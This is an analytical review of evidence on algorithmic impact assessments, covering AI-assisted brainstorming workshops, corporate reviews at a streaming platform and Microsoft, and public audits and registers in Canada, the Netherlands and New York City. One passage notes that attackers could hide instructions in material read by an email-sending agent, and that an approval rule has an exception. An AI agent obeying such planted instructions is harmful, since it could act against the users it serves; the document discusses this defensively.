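Many organisations complete assessments in groups, but most AI tools that help with them are for individuals. *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia, 2026) used ten workshops with 54 people to test whether AI also helps teams. Six teams assessed a chatbot companion and four assessed a system for allocating donor kidneys. Half of the teams assessing each system could ask an AI tool for hints, related incidents, more ideas or help grouping their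 notes.

| Ideas listed | Chatbot, with AI | Chatbot, without AI | Kidney system, with AI | Kidney system, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits | 68 | 29 | 33 | 27 |
| Risks | 96 | 80 | 46 | 42 |
| Mitigations | 78 | 54 | 59 | 29 |
| **Total** | **242** | **163** | **138** | **98** |

Teams with AI listed 48% more ideas for the chatbot. Govers and colleagues report a 22% increase for the kidney system, but the counts in their table give 41%, and 22% is the increase in benefits alone. Risks matter most for finding harms, and they increased by only 20% for the chatbot and 10% for the kidney system. Much of the advantage came from benefits and mitigations. Teams need good mitigations, but listing more benefits does not protect applicants or patients.

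For the chatbot, outside raters judged the risks listed by AI-assisted teams to be somewhat more plausible, likely and severe, but not more original. For the kidney system, the risks were more specific to the product but no more plausible or severe. Govers and colleagues also noticed that people tended to suggest long-term and social risks, while the AI mostly suggested weaknesses of the model itself. The start-ups in the Open Loop trial had the same narrow focus, so a team that relied too much on the AI might only add detail about risks it already covered well.

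Only three teams with AI and three without assessed the chatbot, and only two of each assessed the kidney system, so one unusually talkative team could have changed the totals considerably. The AI tool ran on GPT-4.1, which newer models have surpassed. A newer model might do better on a medical product, but it would not make up for having no transplant patient or surgeon taking part.

### Whether AI drafts make people think less

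In the Farsight trial, people listed more harms once the tool was gone, which is some evidence that it hadn't made them mentally lazy. They seem to have learned a method from it, since several said they now began with possible uses, then considered who would be affected, and then looked for harms. However, they did the final task immediately after using the tool. A developer who relied on it for a year might lose the habit of looking for harms without it.

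The workshops produced more mixed evidence. Fewer than a quarter of the final ideas came directly from the AI, and many participants wanted to think of their own first. But one participant said that under time pressure, team members became "less critical of what the tool said", and another thought the tool was "teaching them not to think". These are individual remarks, and the researchers did not measure how carefully participants thought. The remark about time pressure is still worrying, because real teams often complete assessments just before a deadline.

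The chatbot teams with AI also felt less anxious about the product and more comfortable recommending it to a friend, even though they had listed more risks. Their greater comfort may have been sensible because they had also found more mitigations, though nobody had built any of them. An assessment that makes a team feel better about an unchanged product could make the team less likely to delay it.

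In both trials, participants had to look for harms themselves or choose among suggestions. An AI that fills in the whole form could have a very different effect, because the team might only skim the result and sign it. Six of the people who evaluated the template by Bogucka and colleagues said that software should help fill it in, and the same researchers have proposed a system that completes a draft for experts to review.

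Researchers could test the effect of such drafts by deliberately leaving out a harm. For the welfare model, they could give half the assessors a polished AI draft that never mentions delayed payments and the other half a blank form. If fewer people in the first group identified this harm, the draft would have made them less careful. They could also add a false statement to the draft, such as a claim that applicants receive their money within a day, and count how many assessors corrected it.

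### Why the results may not carry over to real products

Students in these trials could propose mitigations, such as having a person review every decision, without having to hire anyone or face a manager's objections to a late launch. The trials therefore probably exaggerate how readily teams will propose expensive changes.

These trials could also underestimate what people notice. Real teams know their product better than a student who has read one paragraph about it, and they can spend several days researching what they don't know. They may also try harder if someone will read the result. One expert who advised on the Societal Impact Assessment template said that assessments in their organisation improved drastically once researchers learned that managers and executives would see them.

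Volunteers make the results harder to interpret. People who sign up for a study about AI harms are probably more interested in the subject than the average developer. A form might help them more because they take it seriously, or less because they would have thought of the harms anyway.

A more basic problem is that none of the trials compared the listed harms with harms that later happened. A team could list 30 plausible harms and miss the one that makes people lose their homes. Researchers could test for this by giving assessors a description of an unnamed system as it was before launch and seeing whether they predict the harm it went on to cause. The researchers would need obscure cases, because the assessors or a language model might recognise a famous one.

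### A trial with real products

The most useful trial would randomly assign teams that are about to develop real products either to complete an impact assessment or to follow their usual practice. A third group could discuss harms without a form for as many hours as the assessment group spends. This would show whether any benefit came from the form's questions or from the time spent.

The researchers would register every product before the trial began, so that products that teams later abandoned would still count. Each team would also submit its initial design. Reviewers who didn't know which group a team was in could compare that design with the version the team released, and record which changes protected people and which only added paperwork.

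After release, the same outside reviewers would look for harm in every group. They could not rely on the teams' incident reports, because teams that monitor better find more incidents. For the welfare model, the reviewers could contact a random sample of applicants whose payments the office had withheld and ask whether the delay had caused them to miss their rent.

A trial would need far fewer teams to detect an effect on design changes than on serious incidents. Suppose 20% of teams normally make an important protective change before release, and the assessment raises this to 40%. A trial would need about 80 teams in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the assessment instead reduced the share of products with a serious incident from 10% to 5%, the trial would need about 435 teams in each group. Only a very large company, a government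 or several organisations together could run a trial of that size.

A smaller trial that measured only design changes would still greatly improve on the existing evidence. A smaller trial could also count minor harms, such as wrongly delayed payments, which are more common than serious incidents and so easier to compare.

Some organisations can't leave teams unassessed because the law or their own policy requires an assessment. They could randomly assign teams different forms, but this would show only which form works better, not whether using a form is better than not using one. If they introduced a new requirement in some departments a year before others, they could make that second comparison for a year, provided the later departments didn't start using the form early.

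## Studies inside companies that use assessments and checklists

Researchers who study companies from the inside can see how real deadlines, budgets and managers, all absent from the trials, affect assessments. They explain in some detail why assessments stall, but report much less about whether products changed and almost nothing about whether fewer people were harmed.

### 107 assessments at a streaming platform

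Ashar, Ginena and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments at Scale*, analysed 107 impact assessments at an audio-streaming platform that operates in more than 180 countries. They also interviewed eight employees (engineers, product leaders and liaison staff). The paper does not name the platform, but two of its five authors wrote about impact assessments on Spotify's engineering blog in 2022.

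In 2021, the platform set central requirements for teams that build algorithmic systems. Each product team then had a trained representative who helped it complete a form of more than two dozen questions. The questions covered realistic worst cases, tests for unequal outcomes, and any changes the team had made or could make. The representative also reviewed the answers and turned the problems into a plan of short- and long-term work. Every team therefore had trained help, but the person reviewing its answers had also helped with them.

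The assessments covered a significant portion of the personalisation and recommendation systems that product teams considered high priority. The platform used these assessments, which were not technical audits, to find out where a team needed to investigate further.

| Kind of harm | Examples that teams raised |
|---|---|
| Lost opportunities or money | Rankings favour musicians who are already popular; the platform wrongly ends a genuine user's subscription |
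| Misrepresentation | Descriptions stereotype a group; listeners see nothing in their own language |
| Worse service for some people | Recommendations are less relevant in countries where the platform has little data; searches work badly for niche genres |

Some of these harms resemble those of the welfare model. For example, teams worried that the platform could wrongly flag users from particular groups as account abusers and make them verify their accounts again. These teams also thought about listeners and musicians, whereas the European start-ups that had only a draft law to guide them mostly listed technical risks. The teams' training, which included examples of harms, may explain the difference.

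Teams had more trouble acting on what they found. Many did not know how to measure fairness, or how large a difference between groups should prompt a change. They asked for thresholds that would trigger an alert, so they had noticed that their assessments lacked a stopping condition. Some had inherited old systems after a reorganisation and no longer had anyone who understood them well. Teams also lacked the time and engineers to run the recommended tests, and struggled to put this work ahead of other commitments until the whole organisation made it a priority.

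Another obstacle was that one team's system often depended on another's. Suppose the team that builds the welfare investigators' screen discovers that most wrongful flags come from errors in a wage database. If another department runs the database and has no time to correct it, the team has identified the harm and its cause in its assessment but can't remove either.

Ashar and colleagues credit the assessments with starting work that improved recommendations and search, reducing unnecessary use of data, and helping teams add safety mechanisms. But they don't say how many of the 107 systems changed, give no measure of harm before or after, and describe no release that a team delayed or cancelled because of its assessment. They acknowledge that assessments don't always lead to solutions and that their effects aren't always visible.

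The platform could probably have produced a count, because its form asked each team what it had changed. A follow-up a year later could have shown how many of the planned changes teams had made. It still wouldn't prove that the assessments caused those changes, since some teams had started making improvements before they filled in the form.

### Microsoft's reviews of sensitive uses

Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI reviews projects that meet any of three triggers for Sensitive Use. The triggers cover foreseeable misuse as well as intended use, according to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026). Product teams and staff who build systems for particular customers submit cases, and the office advises them on how to proceed.

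The office has received more than 1,900 cases since 2019. More than 450 of them came between July 2025 and June 2026, nearly twice the earlier yearly average. More than 30% of these recent cases involved AI agents or similar autonomous features, and nearly 30% were custom systems for customers. Over the same period, Microsoft also carried out nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features before release.

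These figures count submissions, so they don't show how many projects the reviewers approved unchanged, sent back or refused. Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech* reported in 2023 that Microsoft claimed to have declined to build and deploy specific AI applications. If the claim is true, refusals do happen, but it doesn't show how often.

Microsoft describes a few cases in detail, including Copilot Cowork, an agent that can send emails and schedule meetings for office workers. The reviewers and the company's own testers worried about several risks, including that attackers could hide instructions in material the agent reads. The product team added a rule that users must approve any action that sends or changes content, unless they gave permission in their original instructions. This is a real safeguard with a significant exception. If a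 welfare official told such an agent to write to 50 applicants and stop their payments, the instruction might count as permission, and the letters could go out before anyone had read them.

Another case is Copilot Health, which answers questions using people's health records and data from wearable devices. The reviewers and the product team recognised that users often leave out important details, such as a recent long-haul flight when asking about calf pain. The team designed the product to ask follow-up questions, and more than 250 clinicians helped evaluate it. In May 2026, Microsoft released it only to selected adults in the United States.

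Both cases describe changes to a product or limits on its release, which is better evidence than a completed form. But Microsoft chose which cases to publish, and both products went on sale or into public use, as did the memory features in its separate case study of a Sensitive Use review. A company has little reason to publicise a review that missed a serious harm, or one that ended in a dispute and a cancelled product. It's also unclear what the reviews added, since a team building a health product would probably have consulted clinicians anyway.

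A more convincing example comes from the testing of Microsoft's image generator, MAI-Image-1. Testers found that the model sometimes drew children when the user hadn't asked for them, as in a picture of people on a trampoline. Because of this finding, the team made the safety filter stricter, even though it would then block some harmless pictures.

Microsoft has also adopted stronger rules for AI applications that it obtains from other companies. Uses in restricted categories cannot go ahead. For other uses, teams document the remaining risk, where appropriate, and their reasons for proceeding. The company's assessment template did not require this documentation. A filing in the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, which uses the names of Microsoft's internal policies, includes a pledge to pause development and deployment if the company finds a risk it cannot sufficiently mitigate.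 The published cases don't include one in which Microsoft cancelled a product to honour these commitments.

The company could make its reviews much easier to evaluate by publishing a yearly table of how many cases were approved unchanged, approved with changes, delayed, refused, or withdrawn by the team. The table wouldn't need to name any products. A low number of refusals would still be ambiguous, because it could mean that reviewers approve almost everything or that teams drop their worst ideas before submitting them.

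### Why staff ignore checklists

A central office can review only the projects that reach it, so it depends heavily on ordinary developers. In *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI* (2020), Madaio and colleagues worked with 48 practitioners to design a fairness checklist. They found that a checklist could turn improvised efforts into a regular process and strengthen the position of employees already pushing for fairness, but practitioners feared that colleagues would tick the boxes without thinking.

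Deng and colleagues report that fairness checklists were rarely part of daily work at that time. They cite a 2024 study led by Madaio in which data scientists and product managers rewrote checklist items to suit their projects and built them into their usual tools. Adapting a checklist this way probably makes it more useful, but it also lets a team remove questions it doesn't want to answer.

*Seeing Like a Toolkit* (Wong, Madaio and Merrill, 2023) analysed 27 AI ethics toolkits and found that they gave little guidance on power within organisations. For example, a developer at the welfare office might read in a toolkit that they should consult benefit claimants, but find no advice on how to persuade a director who thinks this would take too long.

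*I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* shows that staff may ignore assessments when they don't see the point of them. In 2023, researchers gathered about 22 hours of observation at a technology organisation by sitting in on meetings and interviewing staff. The organisation's governance team had prepared templates, workflows and training, but data scientists largely ignored the assessment templates. One data scientist skipped the fairness and validation sections of a system design template and recorded only the data sources that mattered for her immediate task. A developer said she would use the assessment templates only if they were mandatory.

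One team did complete the templates, but only after finishing the work, to show clients that it had complied. An auditor who counted completed forms would record this as a success, although the forms came too late to influence the design. The study covers a single organisation, and the researchers could take notes but not make recordings. Still, observing people at work has a considerable advantage over surveying them, because few employees would volunteer in a survey that they skip the fairness section.

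The researchers then tested a way to interest reluctant staff. They used a language model to write short stories in which a product like the participant's own hurts someone in a surprising way. In one story, a maintenance system learns that hardly anyone uses a building's accessible lift and keeps postponing repairs until the lift traps the disabled employee who depends on it. The study had 29 participants, most of whom had no special interest in responsible AI. Participants who read these stories spent about ten times as long identifying harms as those who read more ordinary stories, and identified five times as many new categories of harm.

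So indifference can change, and it may partly be a reaction to dull or irrelevant examples. But the participants only had to think about harms. The test did not show whether they would stay interested when working to a client's deadline.

### Deadlines, promotion and the power to say no

Interested staff still need time and authority. Deng and colleagues found many studies that describe responsible-AI teams as severely understaffed. Roles in design, user research and policy are scarce, and the people who hold them often lack job security. Product teams set the timetable, so fairness evaluations may get only the time left before launch, and specialists report that this limits them to superficial checks. Company review boards are relatively rare and often lack clear authority.

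Promotion incentives can also work against assessments. In interviews for *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025), product managers described having ethical duties but no clear tasks for meeting them, while their rewards depended on releasing products. One said that "promotions and rewards are very tied to shipping stuff" and thought it would be disastrous for a company to block releases without telling people how to move forward.

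Suppose the manager of the welfare model will be judged on whether it launches by June, and she receives the assessment in May. She may care about the applicants and still choose staff training over continued payments, because continuing payments would delay the launch and nobody will measure how many people missed their rent.

Companies can change these incentives. At the streaming platform, employees were more motivated when guidance gave them achievable tasks and when leaders recognised the work. Ashar and colleagues recommend including this work in goals and performance reviews. Deng and colleagues cite recent studies in which some practitioners' performance targets already include documentation for continuous model evaluation. They also find that in-house fairness testing has become more established since 2023. But a documentation target could simply produce more documents, so a target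 for reducing harm would be better if the company can measure the reduction.

Small companies can lack even the time and legal expertise that compliance requires. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes a start-up where one governance officer had been working alone to translate legal requirements into technical tasks. A 90-minute workshop involved colleagues in the work and made them feel more responsible for it, but it did not give anyone more time or legal expertise. The officer remained responsible for final compliance.

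Frimpong (2026) argues in *Ethics Suppression in AI Development* that competition weakens ethical oversight even where companies keep their policies and committees, because shorter release cycles leave reviewers with less time and less power to take concerns to senior managers. This explanation fits what practitioners say about deadlines. But Frimpong studied Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft through public documents and reports, which rarely reveal how a company made a particular decision. All four also face intense competition, so Frimpong could not compare them with companies under less pressure.

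### What interviews can and cannot establish

Most of this evidence comes from interviews, which are a good way to learn how a step fails. The team that completed its forms for clients could explain why, which might not have been apparent from the forms themselves. A small number of interviews can also reveal common problems. If an obstacle affects one in five teams, a random sample of eight has an 83% chance of including at least one affected team (1 − 0.8⁸ ≈ 0.83).

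Small interview studies are poor at measuring how common a problem is. If four of eight randomly chosen teams described an obstacle, the true share in a large company could plausibly be anywhere from 16% to 84%. Real samples are usually less reliable because researchers seldom choose participants at random. People who run a responsible-AI programme may be especially willing to talk about it, and employees may be careful about what they tell a colleague who interviews them.

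Interviews are even weaker evidence that assessments reduce harm. Employees can't show what would have happened without the assessment, and they may never meet the people their product affects. Project records could at least show whether a team wrote down a harm before or after it changed the design.

### Selbst's argument about firms' discretion

The work of the legal scholar Andrew Selbst provides a common explanation for the failures in these studies. In *An Institutional View Of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021), he considers what would happen if the law required technology firms to assess their systems.

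Selbst argues that assessments are most useful when the public can't find out about a system's effects in any other way. But in that situation, only the firm has the knowledge to carry out the assessment, so the law has to leave it some discretion and depend on its willing cooperation. The firm wants to make a profit and avoid liability, so its staff will interpret the legal duty with those aims in mind. Selbst therefore expects that it will be hard, at least in the short term, for assessments to make firms consider social harms early. Outside assessors may not solve the problem, because they would probably depend on the same firms for their income.

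If a private vendor built the welfare model, its lawyers might worry that a sentence such as "delayed payments could lead to evictions" would later appear in court, and they could suggest "delayed payments may cause inconvenience" instead. The form would then no longer identify the main harm, even though nobody had lied or refused to cooperate.

The studies support much of this argument. Product teams at the streaming platform decided which systems had high priority. The team that filled in its templates for clients used them to reassure customers, which is a commercial purpose. Lack of knowledge is a competing explanation, and Deng and colleagues found plenty of it, but training alone would not solve the problem. The streaming teams had trained representatives and still had difficulty finding time for the harms they had identified. (Selbst is also one of the authors of the review by Deng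 and colleagues, so its warnings about empty compliance are not fully independent support for his view.)

However, a firm's interests sometimes match those of the people its system affects. The streaming platform benefits when listeners in new markets get better recommendations, one of the results Ashar and colleagues reported. If Selbst is right, changes should be most common where they also please customers, and rarest where the people harmed have no influence on sales. Welfare applicants would be in the worst position, because the vendor's customer is the welfare office. Researchers could test this by comparing the mitigations teams carried out with those they only listed on the form.

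The studies also provide little evidence about how firms would respond to a legal duty with penalties, since most of them concern companies' own policies. A penalty would give firms a stronger reason to complete the form, but could also give their lawyers more reason to control its contents.

Selbst still thinks assessments can be worthwhile. They encourage firms to consider harms early, and they create records of what developers decided and why. These records can help governments write better rules even if many firms comply poorly. For instance, if 30 of 100 vendors honestly described how they tested their welfare models, a regulator could learn which tests are feasible and which design choices tend to cause wrongful flags, though it could not assume that the other 70 were equally careful. Selbst also expects that documentation could gradually help make accountability a normal part of technical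 work. The growth of fairness testing since 2023 is consistent with this, but regulation and public criticism could also have caused it.

Policymakers can learn from assessments only if someone outside the firm sees the records. Ashar and colleagues published the main themes of 107 assessments, not the completed forms, and Microsoft has described only a few of its more than 1,900 cases. The timing of the records also matters. Selbst suggests that regulators identify "pause points", stages of development when a firm could hand over information. A welfare vendor might file one record after choosing its training data and another after its first tests. The vendor could still write them carelessly, but it could not write the whole assessment after launch and present it as the reasoning behind the design.

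## Official audits and public registers in Canada, the Netherlands and New York City

Canadian federal departments must publish their impact assessments, which companies can keep private. Outsiders can therefore compare the number of published assessments with the number of systems in use. Audit offices can also inspect the systems themselves. Outsiders and auditors have both found many systems without a public assessment, though it is often hard to tell whether anyone broke a rule.

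### Canada's 303 tools and 18 assessments

Canada's directive on automated decisions has applied to new systems since April 2020, but departments were slow to publish AIAs at first. Research Money's early article *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* cited a newspaper report that departments had submitted only one AIA, from the Treasury Board itself. The newspaper also reported that the Department of National Defence had failed to carry out an AIA.

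By April 2024, the Canadian government's public portal had 18 algorithmic impact assessments (AIAs). That month, CTV News' *Federal government used AI in hundreds of initiatives, new research database shows* described a list of 303 automated tools. Federal agencies used 95% of the tools. Joanna Redden of Western University had spent two years compiling the list from news reports, parliamentary documents and access-to-information requests.

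The government explained that many of these tools fall outside the directive, which concerns uses of AI that directly affect individuals or businesses. This is clearly true of some of them. For example, the Canadian Food Inspection Agency uses machine learning to track invasive plants and insects, and the fisheries department uses AI to find marine mammals in aerial photographs.

The list also includes pilots and projects that had ended, such as the Public Health Agency's attempt to find warning signs of suicide on social media. The directive excludes systems in test environments, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, so some pilots never needed an AIA.

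Other exemptions are harder to defend. The Department of National Defence used one platform to shortlist job candidates and another to assess their personality and cognitive ability, in a programme that ended in March 2021. According to the Government of Canada's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making*, the directive then covered only services to outside clients, such as passports and unemployment insurance. The government extended it to internal services in April 2023 (*Law at the Speed of AI*, 2026). If the newspaper's criticism of the department concerned these hiring tools, the department may not have broken any rule, even though the tools helped decide who got a job.

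For some tools, an outsider can't tell whether the directive applies. The Office of the Superintendent of Bankruptcy uses AI to flag people who may not be complying with insolvency rules, and analysts then evaluate the flagged cases. The analysts' involvement doesn't exempt the tool, because the directive also covers systems that only support an official's decision. But the office could argue that flagging comes too early in the process to count as supporting a decision. Departments decide for themselves whether the directive applies, with help from a government guide, and don't have to publish their reasoning.

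A low share of assessed systems can therefore have different causes. The table shows three hypothetical governments, each with 400 systems and 24 published assessments.

| Cause of the low share | Systems that could seriously harm people | Systems the rule covers | Assessments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-compliance | 200 | 200 | 24 |
| Narrow scope | 200 | 24 | 24 |
| Correct exemption | 24 | 24 | 24 |

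Each government has assessed 6% of its systems. If the cause is non-compliance, departments broke the rule 176 times, and stricter enforcement would help. If the cause is the rule's narrow scope, every department complied, and only a wider rule would protect more people. If the unassessed systems were correctly exempted, the government has nothing to fix. To find out which explanation applies to a real government, someone has to examine its unassessed systems.

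The number of tools with a public assessment is also uncertain. Eighteen AIAs for 303 tools would be 6%, but *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of 4%, or about 12 tools. Some AIAs may cover systems that were not on Redden's list, or the two counts may come from different dates.

### How many assessments there are now

The World Privacy Forum (2024) reported 22 published AIAs as of August 2024. Departments have since released more, including two on the Government of Canada's portal: one from November 2024 for the border agency's Remote Reporting programme, and one from November 2025 for a system that helps process applications to extend study permits. The total is therefore at least 24, unless departments have withdrawn some.

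The assessments come from a small part of the government. According to World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground*, the immigration department accounts for nearly half of them. It makes very many decisions about individuals, so it may have more systems that need an AIA. It may also comply better than other departments, and the count can't show which explanation is right.

Old assessments also stay on the portal. One from October 2021 covers the software that recognised proof of vaccination in the ArriveCAN travel app. Canada stopped requiring this proof from travellers in 2022, so the total still includes an assessment of a system that no longer affects anyone.

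### What the register of 409 systems leaves out

In November 2025, the Canadian government published its first register of federal AI systems. *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government* (Government of Canada, 2025) presents the register as a step towards building public trust. It lists 409 systems at 42 organisations, although the federal government has more than 200 departments and agencies.

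According to the Government of Canada, officials assembled this first version of the register from existing records, including AIAs, access-to-information requests and answers to questions in Parliament. The register is therefore a flawed check on the AIAs. If a department never assessed a system and nobody asked about it, the system could be missing from both. The share of systems assessed, if calculated from the register, would then be too high.

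The register records whether each system is in use. Das and colleagues analysed every entry and found that 44% of the systems were in development and 39%, or about 160, were in production. Departments must publish an AIA before a system goes into production, so systems still in development without one aren't overdue.

The 24 known AIAs equal 6% of all registered systems but 15% of those in production. About 21% of registered systems use personal information. If the same share of those in production do, that is about 34 systems, and the AIAs would equal 71% of that number.

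None of these percentages is a compliance rate, because a system can process names without being used in decisions about people, and some of the AIAs cover systems that have closed or may not be in the register. Someone could still truthfully quote 6% to criticise the government, or find a reason to quote 71% to defend it.

Das and colleagues also found that 86% of the systems were designed for government employees. These systems can still cause harm. The welfare model in the earlier example would be one of them, because investigators use it and applicants never see it.

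The border agency uses Fuzzy Search to flag high-risk travellers and goods. The system draws on 28 collections of personal data, more than any other in the register. Das and colleagues found almost nothing in the register about how officers review its flags, so a traveller can't tell from the entry whether a flag leads to an automatic search or whether an officer can ignore it.

The analysis also found that entries usually describe what a system can do and how much time it should save, but rarely how staff learn to use it or recognise its mistakes. Some describe the system as experimental, while others give no indication that it could be wrong. About a quarter don't specify the system's data. Das and colleagues could not find an entry for Chinook, a widely criticised tool for processing visa applications, though they say it may be listed under another name.

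Published AIAs contain some of this missing information. The AIA for the unemployment insurance model, which the register also seems to list, includes the worst outcome for claimants.

Das and colleagues report that few register entries mention a completed AIA, and they suggest that this reveals a gap between the directive and practice. The gap may well exist, but this is weak evidence for it because the register has no field for AIAs, so a department that completed one would have had no obvious place to mention it. Das and colleagues also studied only the wording of the register, not the systems.

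In its *National Action Plan on Open Government Commitment*, the Government of Canada has promised a more detailed register, with information on how each model was trained, how departments check its quality, and what they do about bias. The Treasury Board was due to publish a second version of the register by the end of 2026, after a public consultation from January to March.

In *Canada's proposed AI Register*, Scassa recommends linking each entry to its AIA and suggests adding whether a person oversees the system, how well it performs and whether it generates complaints. Another useful field would be the department's reason for not completing an AIA. Stating that a system only counts whales would be enough to explain why it falls outside the directive. If the stated reason were that an analyst reviews every flag, readers could tell that the department had misunderstood the rule.

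### The deadline for existing Canadian systems

When the government amended the directive in June 2025, it gave departments until 24 June 2026 to bring existing systems into line, according to Etemad (2026) in *SCITUS*.

The government does not appear to have published a count of the systems that met the deadline. The office that maintains the AIA also oversees compliance with the directive, so it could collect this information. For now, the public has only the dates on individual records. The border agency modified its Remote Reporting record in February 2026, and the immigration department modified its record for study permit extensions in March. The deadline could have prompted these changes, but a department might also modify a record just to correct a translation.

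A full count would still not show the most interesting result, which is whether departments changed their systems. The amended questionnaire asks for more detail about a system and its effects, so a department could meet the deadline by answering the new questions without changing the system. Researchers would need to compare the old and new AIAs for each system, then ask the department what it had changed in the system. They should also count any systems that departments shut down shortly before the deadline.

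### Nine Dutch algorithms under inspection

In 2021, the Netherlands Court of Audit, which checks the government's spending and performance, developed basic requirements for algorithms because the government had none. It then audited nine algorithms and published the results in 2022. Three of the nine met all the requirements.

| Algorithm | Met the requirements? | Main problems |
|---|---|---|
| Matching traffic fines to vehicle registrations | Yes | None |
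| Deciding whether someone is medically fit to drive | Yes | None |
| Checking the regularity of benefit payments | Yes | None |
| Forecasting where and when crime is likely | No | The police did not check for bias |
| Assessing passport photographs | No | The agency could not verify the results itself and had not assessed the consequences for data protection |
| The migration directorate's algorithm | No | The directorate had outsourced the work without agreeing who was responsible for what |
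| Awarding COVID-19 support to businesses | No | Weak IT controls |
| Awarding housing benefit | No | Weak IT controls |
| Assessing state pension applications | No | Weak IT controls |

The audit is much better evidence of quality than a count of forms. The auditors found that the passport agency could not confirm for itself that the software assessed photographs correctly, and warned that this could lead to discrimination. The agency could have completed a questionnaire by stating that its contractor had tested the software.

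The results also show that an algorithm can make important decisions and still meet the requirements. The algorithm that assesses drivers passed even though it can affect whether someone keeps their job, while the one that checks photographs, a seemingly simpler task, did not.

Six of the nine algorithms failed the audit, but this doesn't mean that all six hurt people. Six of the nine organisations did not know which employees had access to the algorithm and its data. This is a serious security risk, since someone could steal or alter the data, but the housing benefit decisions might all have been correct. An algorithm could also meet every basic requirement and still make many mistakes.

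Nine algorithms are also too few to estimate how common the problems are. Even if the auditors had chosen them at random, the share of all government algorithms that would fail could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 93%.

The organisations and their ministers had to fix the problems the audit found. The state secretary for digitisation said she would work with the organisations to do so. The auditors found the reactions of the police and the migration service "particularly worrying" because they seemed to conflict with what the state secretary intended.

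The auditors also warned that switching an algorithm off is not always safer. The Social Insurance Bank had stopped using one that assessed applications for personal care budgets. Its staff then had to do more of the work by hand and received fewer warnings about possible misuse. A researcher who counts withdrawn systems as successes should therefore check what replaced them.

### 433 Dutch systems and the incentive to call them low-risk

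In a broader 2024 inquiry, the Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 government organisations about their AI. They reported 433 systems that they were using or had used. For more than half of these systems, the organisations had not weighed the risks against the opportunities. Only 5% of the 433, or about 22, appeared in the public Algorithm Register.

The 5% has the same problem as the Canadian figures, because the 433 systems include 167 experiments and 141 systems that the organisations had already stopped using. If these groups don't overlap, about 125 systems were in regular use. Even if all 22 registered systems were among them, only 18% of the systems in regular use would be registered. But about two-thirds of the 433 systems, such as speech-to-text software, mainly supported internal processes and did not directly affect the public, so many of the gaps in the register may be harmless.

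The missing risk assessments are more worrying, because an organisation can't know that a system is harmless if it has never considered the risks. Some of these systems may be early experiments that will never affect anyone, but even a quick check could confirm that.

The organisations classified most of their systems as "minimal risk". The auditors concluded that they have an incentive to do this because the EU AI Act imposes extra conditions on high-risk systems. For example, a Dutch welfare office whose model stops people's payments when they score high could truthfully describe it as a tool for organising investigators' work and leave out the effect on payments. This would be reclassification if the office had previously called the model high-risk, but if it had chosen the lower category from the start, an auditor would see no change.

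An incentive to misclassify systems doesn't prove that organisations did so. To test this, auditors could take 50 systems classified as minimal risk and have independent lawyers reclassify them without seeing the original answer. If the lawyers put 15 in a higher category, the government would have good evidence that self-classification doesn't work.

The inquiry also found that for 35% of the systems in use, the organisations didn't know whether the system was meeting expectations, in some cases because nobody had set any goals. These organisations are also unlikely to know whom those systems harm.

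The inquiry also counted abandoned systems, which public registers usually miss. Of the 141 systems that organisations had stopped using, 82 (58%) had performed as expected or better. Some ended because the organisation lacked the capacity to develop them further. These cases make it risky to credit impact assessments with every cancelled project. Researchers would need to know how many of the 141 ended because someone had identified a harm, but the published summary doesn't give that number.

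The 2024 inquiry relied on what organisations reported about themselves and did not retest the nine algorithms from the earlier audit, so it can't show whether the six that failed have improved. Auditing the same nine again would be a cheap and useful way to find out, particularly for the police and migration algorithms.

### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires a bias audit, which is narrower than an impact assessment. Employers may use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion only if an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. Employers must also post a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool.

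The auditor's main task is to calculate each group's impact ratio, which is its selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool selects 200 of 400 men (50%) and 120 of 300 women (40%), the ratio for women is 40 ÷ 50 = 0.8. US regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination.

The Local Law 144 audit covers sex, race and ethnicity, but not age or disability. It also doesn't test whether the tool selects good employees. A tool that chose candidates by lottery would get an impact ratio close to 1 for every large group, but it would be useless to the employer and unfair to the best applicants. An impact assessment could identify these problems and would have the employer state what it intended to do about them. Under Local Law 144, an employer that posts a ratio of 0.5 has met its duty to publish, though it might still face a claim under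 other discrimination laws.

In *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for the required information, as a job applicant would. They found audit results from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3.3%).

These low shares do not show that the other employers broke the law. Some may not use automated hiring tools, and others may use them in ways the law doesn't cover. The law applies only to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. Under the city's rules, the tool's output must be the only factor, outweigh every other factor or overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives a tool's score the same weight as an interview can conclude that it is exempt, and it doesn't have to publish that conclusion.

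The 18 postings would mean a compliance rate of 9% if 200 of the 391 employers used tools that the law covers, and 90% if 20 did. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance" because an outsider cannot tell from the absence of an audit on a website whether the employer has obeyed the law.

Nearly all the published audits had impact ratios above 0.8. This might be because most hiring tools treat these groups fairly evenly. But an employer whose audit went badly could also have decided that its tool was exempt and published nothing, or stopped using the tool, in which case the law would have worked as intended. Readers can't tell which of these happened from the published audits alone.

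The Office of the New York State Comptroller (2025), in *Enforcement of Local Law 144*, found that the responsible city department relied mainly on complaints to enforce the law and had received only two between July 2023 and June 2025. State auditors also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, and 75% of the calls did not reach the right department.

A complaints system was always likely to fail here because candidates usually learn about a hiring tool from the employer's notice. An employer that illegally gives no notice also makes a complaint less likely.

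The city department reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. State auditors checked the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases. These are not proven violations, and some could be legitimate exemptions. But if even five were real, the city missed most of the violations among the companies it reviewed.

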